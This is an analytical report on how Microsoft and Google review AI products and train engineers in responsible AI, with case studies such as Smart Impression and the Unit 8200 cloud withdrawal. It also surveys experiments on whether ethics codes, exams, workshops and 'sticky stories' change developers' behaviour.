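The vice-presidents on the council come from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. They have the authority to delay a product, which most of the ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues lacked. They also have commercial reasons not to delay one, as did the members of Google's executive council. In its account of these bodies, Microsoft does not explain who decides when the Office of Responsible AI and a product division disagree.

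One Microsoft testing group, the AI Red Team, is outside the product divisions. It attacks high-risk systems before release to find out how they fail. It carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Product teams usually test lower-risk systems themselves.

### The dismissal of the ethics and society team

In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped designers and engineers apply principles that they found too abstract. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, according to Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023). They reported that a vice-president told the team in 2022 that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.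 Scott was also responsible for oversight through the council.

Team members had warned that Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from text, could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. They suggested blocking artists' names from prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting the suggestion. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

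Microsoft said that it remained committed to responsible AI and that over six years it had increased the number of people working on it in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. The Office survived the cuts, so Microsoft's reviews did not end, and most of the people who left the team in 2022 had moved to other jobs in the company. But the dismissal removed specialists who worked on a product's design, at a time when executives wanted to release products faster. A reviewer who first sees a product shortly before launch has fewer ways to change it.

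### What makes a use sensitive

Microsoft gives closer scrutiny to what it calls Sensitive Uses. A team must report a system to the Office of Responsible AI if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might
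- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble

The test includes foreseeable misuse, so a team cannot avoid review by describing only the customers it hopes to have. The team still has to recognise the risk, and to make this easier, Microsoft now asks employees a short set of factual questions about a generative AI product and uses the answers to assign requirements automatically. The process therefore relies less on an engineer's sense of what counts as an ethical problem. A wrong answer could still result in less demanding requirements for a risky product, and Microsoft has added quality checks.

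Specialists in fields such as engineering, law, social science and international relations then advise the product team. They can call on a wider panel for difficult questions, including those about human rights. At the end, they issue requirements for that case, which often go beyond the Standard.

### One review from submission to release

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the review of Smart Impression, a feature for radiologists. A radiology report ends with an "impression", a summary of the important findings that other doctors use to decide on treatment. Smart Impression drafts this summary from the radiologist's notes. The feature needed a Sensitive Use review because it applied generative AI to a tool that supports healthcare decisions.

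The reviewers and the product team identified several risks, including that the software could add a finding the radiologist had not made. The team tested each version with automated checks and with practising radiologists, looking for invented findings and for omissions, such as the location of an abnormality.

The Sensitive Uses team issued requirements, and the product team based its safeguards on them. The feature stays off until the radiologist asks for a draft. The software then displays a warning that AI wrote the text, and the draft cannot enter the patient's record until the radiologist reviews and approves it. The team also added a way to report problems and documented the software's limits.

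Microsoft first released the feature to a small group of more than 100 radiologists, who used it on 40,000 reports. The team interviewed some of them, visited three sites and changed the model before a wider public preview. By the end of that preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits. Microsoft then made the feature available across the United States.

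In this case, reviewers set conditions and the team met them. But Microsoft does not describe the design before the review, so it is unclear which safeguards came from the reviewers. A company selling to hospitals might have required a radiologist's approval anyway. The acceptance figures are also weak evidence of safety, because a busy radiologist may approve a draft that contains a mistake. Microsoft's reviewers know this risk and often look for ways to reduce overreliance in health products. Microsoft does not give an error rate for the finished feature.

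When Microsoft tested a version of its Phi-4 model that accepts speech, the model guessed sensitive facts about the speaker, such as their personality or country of origin, in 27 per cent of test prompts. Instructing the model not to do so reduced this to 0.4 per cent. Microsoft also tightened a filter on its image generator, MAI-Image-1, to reduce the risk of showing children in troubling situations, and accepted that the filter would also block some harmless pictures.

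### What the review totals show

From July 2025 to June 2026 Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. Over 30 per cent concerned AI agents or similar autonomous functions, and nearly 30 per cent involved custom systems for particular customers. Since 2019 the programme has processed more than 1,900 submissions, so almost a quarter of them came in the latest year.

The company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features over the same twelve months, or about ten per working day, compared with more than 1,300 cases in calendar year 2024. Outsiders cannot tell how thorough the reviews were without knowing how many people did them or how long they took.

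The totals show that teams use the process more each year, but not whether it changes decisions. Neither the 2026 report nor the chapter on release decisions in the 2025 report gives a count of refusals, delayed launches or products that reviewers altered, so readers cannot tell how many of the 1,900 submissions reviewers refused, if any.

The case studies cannot fill this gap, because Microsoft chose them and each one ends in a release. The refusals that Horvitz mentions cannot fill it either, because he does not name the customers. A few decisions are public enough for outsiders to examine more closely.

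### The 2022 limits on face analysis

When Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022, it announced that Azure Face, its cloud service for analysing faces, would stop inferring emotions from people's expressions. It also withdrew features that estimated gender and age or described a person's smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. New customers lost access first, and existing customers could use the features until June 2023.

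Microsoft said that experts inside and outside the company had noted that scientists do not agree on what emotions are. The experts also doubted that expressions indicate the same feelings across regions and groups of people, and raised concerns about privacy. These objections closely match the Standard's requirement that a system be fit for purpose. Because a smile may not represent happiness, for example, a team must explain how well a model's output represents what it is meant to measure.

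This is good evidence that the Standard affected a product. Microsoft withdrew features it was already offering and cited a specific requirement, while complaining that the law lagged behind the technology. Outside critics may also have contributed, since the company mentions external experts. Microsoft promised only not to provide "open-ended API access" to emotion inference, meaning access that any customer could build into any software, so narrower uses remained possible.

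Microsoft kept selling facial recognition itself, but customers now had to apply for access and keep to approved uses. The company had already pledged in 2020 not to sell the technology to US police. It modelled the new controls on those for Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice. A Sensitive Uses review had led Microsoft to limit who could buy that service and to add technical checks that the speaker was taking part.

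### Services to an Israeli military unit

Microsoft sold cloud storage, AI services and other software to Israel's defence ministry. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance* reports that an Associated Press investigation in February 2025 examined the military's use of the company's products. Employees and members of the public also raised concerns. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts.

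That May, Microsoft (2025) said in *Microsoft statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken the company's terms. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) describes a joint investigation that The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published on 6 August. They reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

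On 25 September Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services used by the agency, Unit 8200. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company's ongoing review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because it protects its customers' privacy.

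Outside exposure led to this withdrawal. Microsoft's first review cleared the customer, and the company began the second because of the article. Smith's explanation that the company does not read customers' files partly accounts for the failure. But the evidence he cited in September came from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. At least some of it may have been available in May, when the company was mainly looking for signs that its technology had helped to target or harm people. Reviewers may have needed the journalists' details to recognise what an ordinary storage record meant.

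The company's rules still mattered once the facts were public. Smith based the decision on the principle that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Because the usage policy already contained that prohibition, the company could stop the services without writing a new rule or proving that anyone had died as a result. Google, by contrast, had accepted limited rights to restrict what Israel did under Project Nimbus. But Microsoft was also under pressure from its staff, and a dozen employees had been arrested or fired after protests. It is hard to know whether the company would have acted on the prohibition without that pressure and the press reports.

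Smith did not mention the Responsible AI Standard. Its reviews mainly cover AI that Microsoft builds or deploys, but this case largely concerned a customer's use of ordinary cloud storage. A company that reviews every AI product before launch can still miss this kind of use if it does not also monitor existing contracts. Microsoft had more closely scrutinised its emergency help to Israel in finding hostages after the attacks of 7 October 2023. It approved some requests and refused others, but has not said what it refused.

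The withdrawal was limited, because Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It may also have had little effect on the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the intercepted calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to Guardian reporting quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Lawfare reported that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data before Microsoft cut off access.

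## How companies train engineers and product teams

Reviews at Google and Microsoft depend partly on product teams recognising when their work needs scrutiny. Both companies train staff to do this in three main ways. A company-wide course, often compulsory, introduces the principles. Courses for particular roles cover the decisions people in those jobs make, and in facilitated workshops, teams examine their own products. The courses reach thousands of employees a year, and the workshops far fewer.

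### Company-wide and role-based courses

Google built its first course in 2018 from material by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University and added content about its own new principles. More than 100 employees tried the course that year. The center's toolkit contains seven exercises, starting with "ethical risk sweeping", in which a team looks for choices that could seriously harm someone or cause acute moral controversy. Santa Clara University also tells managers to decide how to reward good use of the exercises, for example in performance reviews. Google's updates from 2018, 2021 and 2022 do not describe any such rewards.

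Google reported that more than 32,000 employees had "engaged in" training on its AI principles by 2022. An introductory course for engineers and new technical hires covered each principle and the applications that Google ruled out at the time. More than 13,000 employees took the Responsible Innovation Challenge, a set of puzzles, quizzes and games that tested how well they remembered concepts such as unfair bias. Google shortened its four-part self-study course on technology ethics to a single part after feedback from staff.

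Microsoft covers responsible AI in Trust Code, its general training on business conduct, and reports that 99 per cent of employees have completed the latest edition. Responsible AI is one of the course's most prominent topics, but the company does not say how much of the course it takes up.

Role-based courses can be more specific. Google required Cloud employees who deal with customers to take one called AI Principles in Practice, and offered a version to everyone else. Sales staff are often the first to hear what a customer wants to do with a product, so they are well placed to notice deals that reviewers should see. In a smaller programme, 27 employees chosen from 191 applicants were trained in the principles and wrote hypothetical case studies, including one on genome datasets.

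In 2026 Microsoft introduced learning paths for different roles, and more than 3,000 engineers attended its workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. In threat modelling, engineers work out how a system could fail or be attacked so that they can prevent it. For example, an agent might misuse a tool or gain permissions it should not have, or an attacker might plant false information in its memory. Microsoft has written these techniques into its Responsible AI Standard and security rules, so engineers will have to use them at work. But threat modelling is mainly about making an agent safe to run, and a team could do it well without asking whether the company should build that agent.

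### What completion figures leave out

A completion figure such as Microsoft's 99 per cent counts everyone who finished the course, whether they learned a great deal from it or clicked through it in half an hour. For training to change a decision, the engineer in the earlier recruiting example may have to recognise a risky feature months after taking the course. She then needs time to submit the feature for review and a manager who will accept a delay.

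Google's quiz came closer to measuring learning, but the company's 2022 update reports the number of participants but not their scores. High scores would show only that people remembered the material. A company could learn more by checking whether trained teams submit risky projects for review more often, or earlier, than similar teams that have not taken the course yet. It would have to do this before almost everyone has taken the course. Neither company reports such a comparison alongside its training figures.

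Research suggests that AI product teams' awareness of ethical issues has grown faster than their skill in handling them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not think of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Participants in more recent studies could usually explain why such issues mattered. In more than 120 of the studies, even staff assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise or training to do it well.

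Some of the mistakes were basic. Participants in one study tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. In the recruiting tool, this would leave career breaks in the CVs, and the software could still mark down women because of them. Other practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to justify their model. Someone could pass a course on why fairness matters and still make these mistakes.

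Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, and most relied on interviews, so the research shows much more about what staff think of their training than about its effects. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft.

### How staff learn on the job

*Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who build AI products and 24 who had created training for them, at 16 organisations. Although some had taken compulsory courses, most had learned about responsible AI largely by searching internal websites, research papers, books and social media themselves. One educator said a newcomer might miss the company's own resources because its preferred term for the subject had changed over the years. A product manager first thought seriously about responsible AI when artists protested online about Lensa, an app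 whose image generator was trained on their work without their consent.

Participants also learned from colleagues through team chats and reading groups, and some became the local expert while still learning. This can work well if a colleague has time and knows the subject. It is harder when the manager needs to learn, and one interviewee described team leads who shut down the discussion. *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio, 2025) reports on workshops with 21 industry educators, which found a significant gap between existing training and the way staff learn from each other, for example by working out together what a principle requires.

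Much of the formal material treated ethics as a computing problem. Educators taught fairness through coding exercises because engineers were comfortable with them and code is easy to mark. One educator had learners reproduce a method for reducing gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. The educator worried that learners would conclude some linear algebra could solve gender bias, but also thought that many would not care about the subject without the exercise.

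Other courses taught the company's procedures. One educator compared their goal to that of a daily team meeting, which is judged by "did we do the process?" rather than by whether it produced anything useful. Such training can encourage means-ends decoupling, where teams file the form but don't change their products. It also does not guarantee that staff know the principles. Another educator recalled a colleague's finding that employees said they had heard of their company's AI principles but could not name one.

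Companies also wanted short courses that could reach many people. Educators generally thought live discussion in small groups worked better for questions of social harm, but self-study was cheaper to offer to everyone. Some educators had to fit their material into 45 minutes to an hour, or into a five-minute video. Many learners wanted brevity too, and asked for exact instructions on how to satisfy the company's review. Educators replied that the right answer often depended on the product and the people it affected.

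Practitioners and educators both said that courses did little to prepare staff for disagreement at work. An engineer may understand a fairness problem and still not know how to raise it with a manager who wants to launch. Educators found this hard to teach. The interviews may make the situation look better than it is, because all the practitioners had some experience of responsible AI and many were probably already interested in it. Most participants were in the United States, and the researchers all worked at a large technology company at the time of the study.

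### Google's Moral Imagination workshops

Google's Moral Imagination workshops provide the live small-group discussion that many educators wanted. "Moral imagination" here means recognising that one's view of a decision is limited and imagining other ways to see it. A whole team attends, usually for one or two days. In the pilot Google reported in 2022, 248 employees from 23 teams took part.

Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) argued in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* that neither courses nor reviews reach teams when they make many of their choices. Google's teams have a lot of freedom to decide what to build before they take a proposal to senior managers, and review mostly comes later, when the design is harder to change. A course can change one engineer's mind, but that engineer still has to persuade the others. Several team members may share a concern but stay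 silent because each assumes nobody else has it. A workshop lets them discuss the concern with the people who can act on it.

The process starts with an intake meeting (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026, *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*). The facilitators meet the person who asked for the workshop, often a team lead or product manager. They find out what the team is building and how its members work together, agree on goals, and check that the team wants to take part. They then write a scenario about the team's technology. In the 2023 version of the method, the scenario was set five or ten years in the future and ended on a cliffhanger.

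In the first phase, Reflect, participants discuss their assumptions about the product and hear the scenario. They then play people with a stake in the product, such as users, regulators, members of affected communities or someone trying to misuse it. The role-play is meant to show engineers problems that are hard to see from their usual position.

The Articulate phase is a structured discussion of what came up in the role-play. Facilitators ask which values are at stake, whose interests the product affects, what the team is responsible for and what it does not know. They may introduce a concept such as autonomy or dignity when participants struggle to express a concern. Early workshops used more formal philosophy, but facilitators moved to plain language because the terminology put engineers off.

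In the Action phase, the team writes "responsibility objectives", each of which commits it to a specific step, such as an investigation, a design change or a further review. The team adds these to the documents it already uses to run the project, such as its quarterly goals or product requirements, so managers can track an ethical commitment in the same way as a technical task. Teams may also decide to give a goal lower priority or drop it.

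### An example: Intentional Rain

*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) contains a complete exercise about a fictional product. In 2034, the Dublin company Intentional Rain Research, working with the United Nations, learns to steer rain clouds by changing the air pressure. A machine-learning model calculates where to intervene. The company brings rain to the country of Dryland after years of drought, and world leaders celebrate.

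Six weeks later, journalists report that heavy rain has washed away topsoil in Dryland and reduced its harvest per acre. An area to the southeast now gets much less rain. In neighbouring Beeland, farmers report a sharp fall in the number of honeybees, which their crops need for pollination. Beeland's president says that the country never consented to the project. The company cannot quickly explain what went wrong because both the weather and its own model are too complex.

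Participants play Beeland's farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers and a UN spokesperson. Each group prepares an opening statement and questions for the others, and the facilitator then runs a mock public hearing. An engineer playing a farmer has to argue against a product that worked as intended, making rain fall where its designers wanted it. Afterwards, participants discuss what mattered most to each group, where their interests conflicted and what each should do next.

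The published facilitator notes list issues for the discussion to bring out: the company did not involve the people of either country in developing the technology, although it affected both, and the company gained great power over a shared resource. The notes suggest releasing such a system on a small scale first and expanding only when there is good evidence about its harms.

A team could turn that last suggestion into a responsibility objective by committing to run the system in one district for a full growing season, measure rainfall and harvests in the surrounding districts, and share the results with farmers there before any expansion. This would change the launch plan, but a promise to "consider affected communities" probably would not. The invented product gives engineers some distance from their own work, though Google's facilitators normally tailor the scenario to what the team is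 building.

### Why workshops fail

The 2026 study by Lange and colleagues draws on more than 70 workshops held between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. The team used facilitators' notes, worksheets and interviews with facilitators and participants, and one researcher observed ten workshops. They closely analysed a varied selection of well-documented workshops, then looked for the same patterns in the rest. They identified 24 ways a workshop can fail.

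Their explanation centres on "epistemic trust", meaning how credible participants find a workshop, its facilitators and its content. They divide it into five dimensions and propose nine design principles for building it.

| Dimension | What participants need to believe | Design principles |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The discussion bears on decisions in their own project | Tailor the content to the project |
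| Inclusivity | They can safely disagree with senior colleagues | Share out speaking time; explain the purpose of role-play |
| Agency | Ethical questions are partly their responsibility | Have participants do the reasoning |
| Authority | The facilitators understand the technology | Combine expertise in ethics and engineering; challenge people without attacking them |
| Alignment | The workshop will help their work | Present ethics as a resource and not a judgement; agree on goals openly; put the results into project documents |

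Participants may distrust an ethics workshop before it starts. In one team working on computing infrastructure, an engineer said that "ethics is subjective" and asked whether the facilitators had come to impose constraints. The facilitators later learned that the team had found earlier corporate training abstract and irrelevant. Other participants were wary because an ethics review had given them recommendations they could not apply. A poor compulsory course may therefore make engineers less willing to take part in better training.

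Facilitators could also lose participants' attention quickly. When one made a mistake about the architecture of a team's system, several engineers visibly disengaged. A colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still applied to the actual system. The team re-engaged, but facilitators in other workshops could not always recover from such errors.

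Seniority caused a different problem. In one workshop, a senior manager spoke first and presented the ethical issues as justifications for decisions the team had already made, and junior members said little. The facilitators then started collecting written answers before discussion and inviting junior engineers by name to speak. By the afternoon, those engineers were raising concerns that contradicted their manager. Elsewhere, some quiet participants gave only short, reluctant answers when a facilitator called on them.

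Participants sometimes agreed that an issue was serious and then passed it to someone else, saying it was a policy decision or that the legal department would have to comment. They may have been right about who had the final say, but an engineer who can't approve a policy can still test a feature or propose another design. Facilitators therefore tried to bring the discussion back to what the team controlled.

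Deadlines were another obstacle, as teams close to a major launch tended to postpone the training even though their decisions would soon be hard to reverse. Ali and colleagues found the same pressure around launch decisions.

Workshops that ended in general conversation usually had little lasting effect, even when the discussion was good. Teams that wrote responsibility objectives into their project documents showed signs of returning to them later. One team shelved its objectives after a corporate restructuring changed its product's scope, but colleagues in neighbouring teams remained interested in the presentation and internal website it had made about the ethical issues.

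Four of the 24 failures come from design choices that have both benefits and drawbacks. The most serious one for a company's principles comes from tying ethics to product goals. Facilitators win engineers' trust by showing that ethical reflection will improve the product. But if they rely too heavily on that argument, participants may have no reason left to object to a harmful feature that would sell well. The ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed faced a similar problem.

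### What the workshops have changed

Google said in 2022 that the pilot had led to deeper and continuing ethics consultations on products, but gave no figures. Lange and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that they were studying the method's effectiveness separately. Their 2026 study still does not formally evaluate outcomes. They present the failure modes and design principles as practitioners' hypotheses and have not tested whether the principles prevent the failures.

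The participants were also unusual because every team had volunteered, though some members were reluctant. The study has no data on teams that declined to take part, and its findings may not apply to compulsory workshops. Facilitators followed up with teams when they could but not systematically, so Lange and colleagues cannot say how many responsibility objectives teams carried out or how long any change in attitudes lasted.

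All seven authors worked at Google for at least part of the research, and several helped develop the method they were assessing. They acknowledge that facilitators' judgements may be self-serving. Three still worked at Google and held stock in its parent company when the paper appeared. The paper's detailed account of what went wrong is more persuasive than a list of successes would be, but it comes mostly from people with an interest in the programme.

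The study describes five workshops in detail. In the most promising one, the facilitators saw a product team losing interest, dropped the planned agenda and asked which technical challenge concerned the team most. The team then discussed a conflict between fairness and the need to handle more users, and committed to revised responsibility objectives for the next development cycle. None of the five accounts describes a redesigned product, a delayed launch or a cancelled project. Google could look for such effects by giving early workshops to a randomly chosen half of the interested teams and comparing their later design decisions with those of the teams still waiting.

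## Tests of whether codes and training change behaviour

Google's workshop records and the companies' completion figures do not show whether training changes what staff do. Researchers have tested parts of that question in other ways. In one experiment, they showed software developers a code of ethics before asking them to respond to written dilemmas. Studies of other workplaces have examined how companies enforce codes and how often financial advisers commit misconduct. In a more recent experiment, researchers tried to engage AI developers who thought responsible AI had little to do with their work.

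### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The ACM says the code should "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The professionals worked in the United States and had at least five years' experience.

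Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered the same 11 dilemmas, each time choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure.

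One dilemma resembled a dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car software that a Waymo engineer had taken home. Participants could download data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home, or stay longer at the office. Among the professionals, 84 per cent chose to stay at the office, whether they had seen the code of ethics (41 of 49) or not (47 of 56).

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any dilemma. The researchers tracked whether students opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page that introduced it, and excluding the two who did neither did not change the result. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that keeping the code up to date was still admirable, but that the profession now had to ask what else could promote ethical behaviour.

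The experiment could have missed a modest effect. On a dilemma about collecting user data, 59 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the second option, against 46 per cent of those who did not. Among students, the figures were 52 and 35 per cent. Gaps of this size can easily arise by chance in such small groups. By a standard calculation, a comparison of two groups of about 50 people has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly 30 percentage points or more. Testing 11 dilemmas separately makes detection harder.

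The comparison was also narrow because both groups read that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what a specific code adds to that general statement. Participants spent a few minutes with the text and had no training in how to apply it. They faced no deadline, manager or penalty, and they reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work. The result therefore suggests that a document staff read once will have little effect, but it is weak evidence about companies that train people to use their principles and enforce them.

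Earlier experiments in other fields had more encouraging results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions in simulations when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Codes may work better in some occupations than others. Mittelstadt considered the ACM's code short and theoretical, with little grounded advice, which could help explain why developers did not answer differently after reading it.

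In another dilemma, participants had to say whether they would write software to cheat a test, as Volkswagen had done to pass emissions inspections. Nineteen students recognised the scandal, and none of them would write the software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers suggested that familiar scandals might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But they did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

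### Enforcement and ethics exams in other workplaces

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work to compare the influence of a person's character, the issue at stake and the organisation. Merely having a code had no detectable effect on people's choices, but staff made fewer unethical choices where the organisation strongly enforced its code. This fits the ACM experiment, which involved no enforcement.

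*Good apples in good barrels* notes that, despite 30 years of research, the conclusion about enforcement depends on a limited number of studies. It also reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. Organisations that enforce their codes may also hire more carefully or have better managers, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of enforcement.

Rules for engineers are also hard to enforce, because a company must be able to recognise a breach, and an unfair product is often harder to identify than a false expense claim. A company could more easily discipline a manager who hides a product from review. That would probably lead teams to file more forms, but it would not make them think harder about their answers.

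Better evidence on teaching comes from finance. In the United States, many investment advisers qualify by passing an exam called the Series 66. In 2010, the examiners cut the share of the exam covering rules and ethics from 80 to 50 per cent and gave the rest to technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the older exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

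That difference is relative. If 8 in every 1,000 advisers who took the newer exam committed misconduct (an invented figure), 6 in every 1,000 who took the older exam would have. Both groups had studied some ethics, so the study measured the effect of more coverage. A comparison with advisers who had no ethics training might give a different result.

The researchers concluded that the older exam had changed advisers' sense of what conduct was acceptable. They also found a lasting difference in cases such as fraud and theft, according to MIT Sloan's article on the study, which shares its title, *Can ethics be taught?* Learning more rules probably doesn't explain that difference, since advisers would know without an exam that theft is forbidden.

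The exam had the most effect on the least experienced advisers. Advisers with a history of misconduct, and those in firms where it was common, often behaved the same whichever version they had taken. Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave employers with scandals, sometimes before the scandal became public.

This study measured conduct at work over years, which makes it much stronger evidence than a survey of intentions, but it is harder to apply to AI companies. An adviser has to pass the exam to qualify, while an engineer can usually build AI products without passing any ethics test. An adviser can also decide alone not to cheat a client, whereas product decisions involve many people, and even ethics staff work within what Ahlawat and colleagues call a "limited decision space". AI developers are also further from the people they might harm, and Mittelstadt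 cites research linking such distance to more unethical professional behaviour.

The findings about firms probably carry over better. If managers reward staff mainly for shipping on time, even a good course may have little effect. Training may work best for new employees who have not yet absorbed the company's habits. Some of the employees it does influence may resign, as some Google employees did over Project Maven, and they can then no longer object internally to later projects.

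### Developers who think responsible AI does not concern them

Most studies of responsible AI tools have drawn on people who already care about the subject, but Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, sought out people who do not. They first spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation with a governance team, training modules and assessment templates. In the project meetings they attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist, asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

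The researchers thought that familiar news stories about race and gender bias were part of the problem. Developers had heard so many that they no longer paid attention, and concluded that a system that did not handle race or gender raised no issues. The ACM experiment suggested that well-known scandals could influence developers, but they may do so only when developers see a resemblance to their own project.

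Nahar and colleagues therefore used a language model to write "sticky stories" about surprising, severe and specific harms that a developer's own system might cause. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The software gives the accessible lift low priority because only one disabled employee uses it, and the lift breaks down with him inside. The model produced such stories by combining types of harm with people the system might affect, including groups that developers tend to overlook. It rewrote predictable plots and selected the most severe results.

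The researchers wanted participants without a special interest in ethics, so they advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation and screened out applicants who showed high interest in responsible AI. They analysed sessions with 29 practitioners, five of whom turned out to be committed to the subject anyway. Each participant examined their own project using two fairness goals from Microsoft's Impact Assessment guide, listing possible harms and ways to reduce them. They did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to read either sticky stories or ordinary ones that the same model had written from a single simple prompt.

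| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms found in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms found in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The differences in time and in new categories were statistically significant. One participant, who worked on code generation, had dismissed responsible AI and spent two minutes on the first task without listing any harms. After reading the stories, this person called one scenario "very implausible" but accepted that the system could be biased towards English. Another participant asked whether they could copy an ordinary story into the form.

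Both kinds of story were about the same length, so reading time alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although participants could ask for more stories. The increase in categories is less convincing because the model that wrote the sticky stories started from a list of harm types, drawn partly from the same earlier research that the team later used to classify participants' answers. Some participants may have listed more categories because the stories supplied them. However, the researchers saw shallow copying only among people who had read ordinary stories, and readers of sticky stories more often questioned their own assumptions.

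Sticky stories could also direct attention to the wrong risks, because a team that concentrates on an unlikely disaster may have less time for a common, milder fault. In a separate check, a language model classified 89 per cent of sticky stories as relevant to the system, compared with 98 per cent of ordinary stories, because some of the sticky ones were too dramatic.

The experiment directly measured how people behaved during a session of about an hour, with a researcher present. Its evidence about later action is much weaker. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants and nine replied. Six of the nine had read sticky stories, and they described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, checking training data more carefully and adding safety filters. None of the three who had read ordinary stories described a concrete change to their product. Nobody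 verified these accounts, and people who had made changes may have been more willing to reply.

### Before-and-after evidence on AI ethics courses

Nahar and colleagues compared two randomly assigned groups, which evaluations of courses often don't do. *We Are AI* (2025) reports on a public course for people without a technical background, which ran twice in 2023. Participants rated their understanding of responsible AI out of 10 before and after the course. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in the summer group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the autumn group.

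Only 30 people completed both surveys, and there was no untrained comparison group. People who have just given their time to a course may also overrate what they learned. Most participants still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. The ratings suggest that the course made people more confident about the subject, but nobody asked them to apply that knowledge to a product, as engineers need to do.

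Prégent and Grinbaum designed a course for engineers and reviewers that is closer to that work (*Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, 2026). In a three-hour session, small groups spend 90 minutes on a realistic case. They identify its ethical problems, link each one to a general requirement such as fairness or human oversight, and choose practical measures. They then look for conflicts between those measures. For example, detailed logs make it easier to hold a system's operators to account but can expose users' private data.

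In early pilots, participants had trouble linking the problems they found to the relevant requirement. Self-ratings might not have revealed this. Researchers could use the same exercises as a test by giving trained and untrained engineers an unfamiliar case and having assessors mark the answers without knowing who took the course. That would measure skill, but a skilled engineer might still not report a problem when a launch is close.

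### A trial that reaches the launch decision

None of these studies followed trained teams as far as a launch decision, though a large company could run one that did. It would train a random half of the teams first, as in the comparison suggested for Google's workshops, but would also include teams that had not volunteered. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues discuss what they learn.

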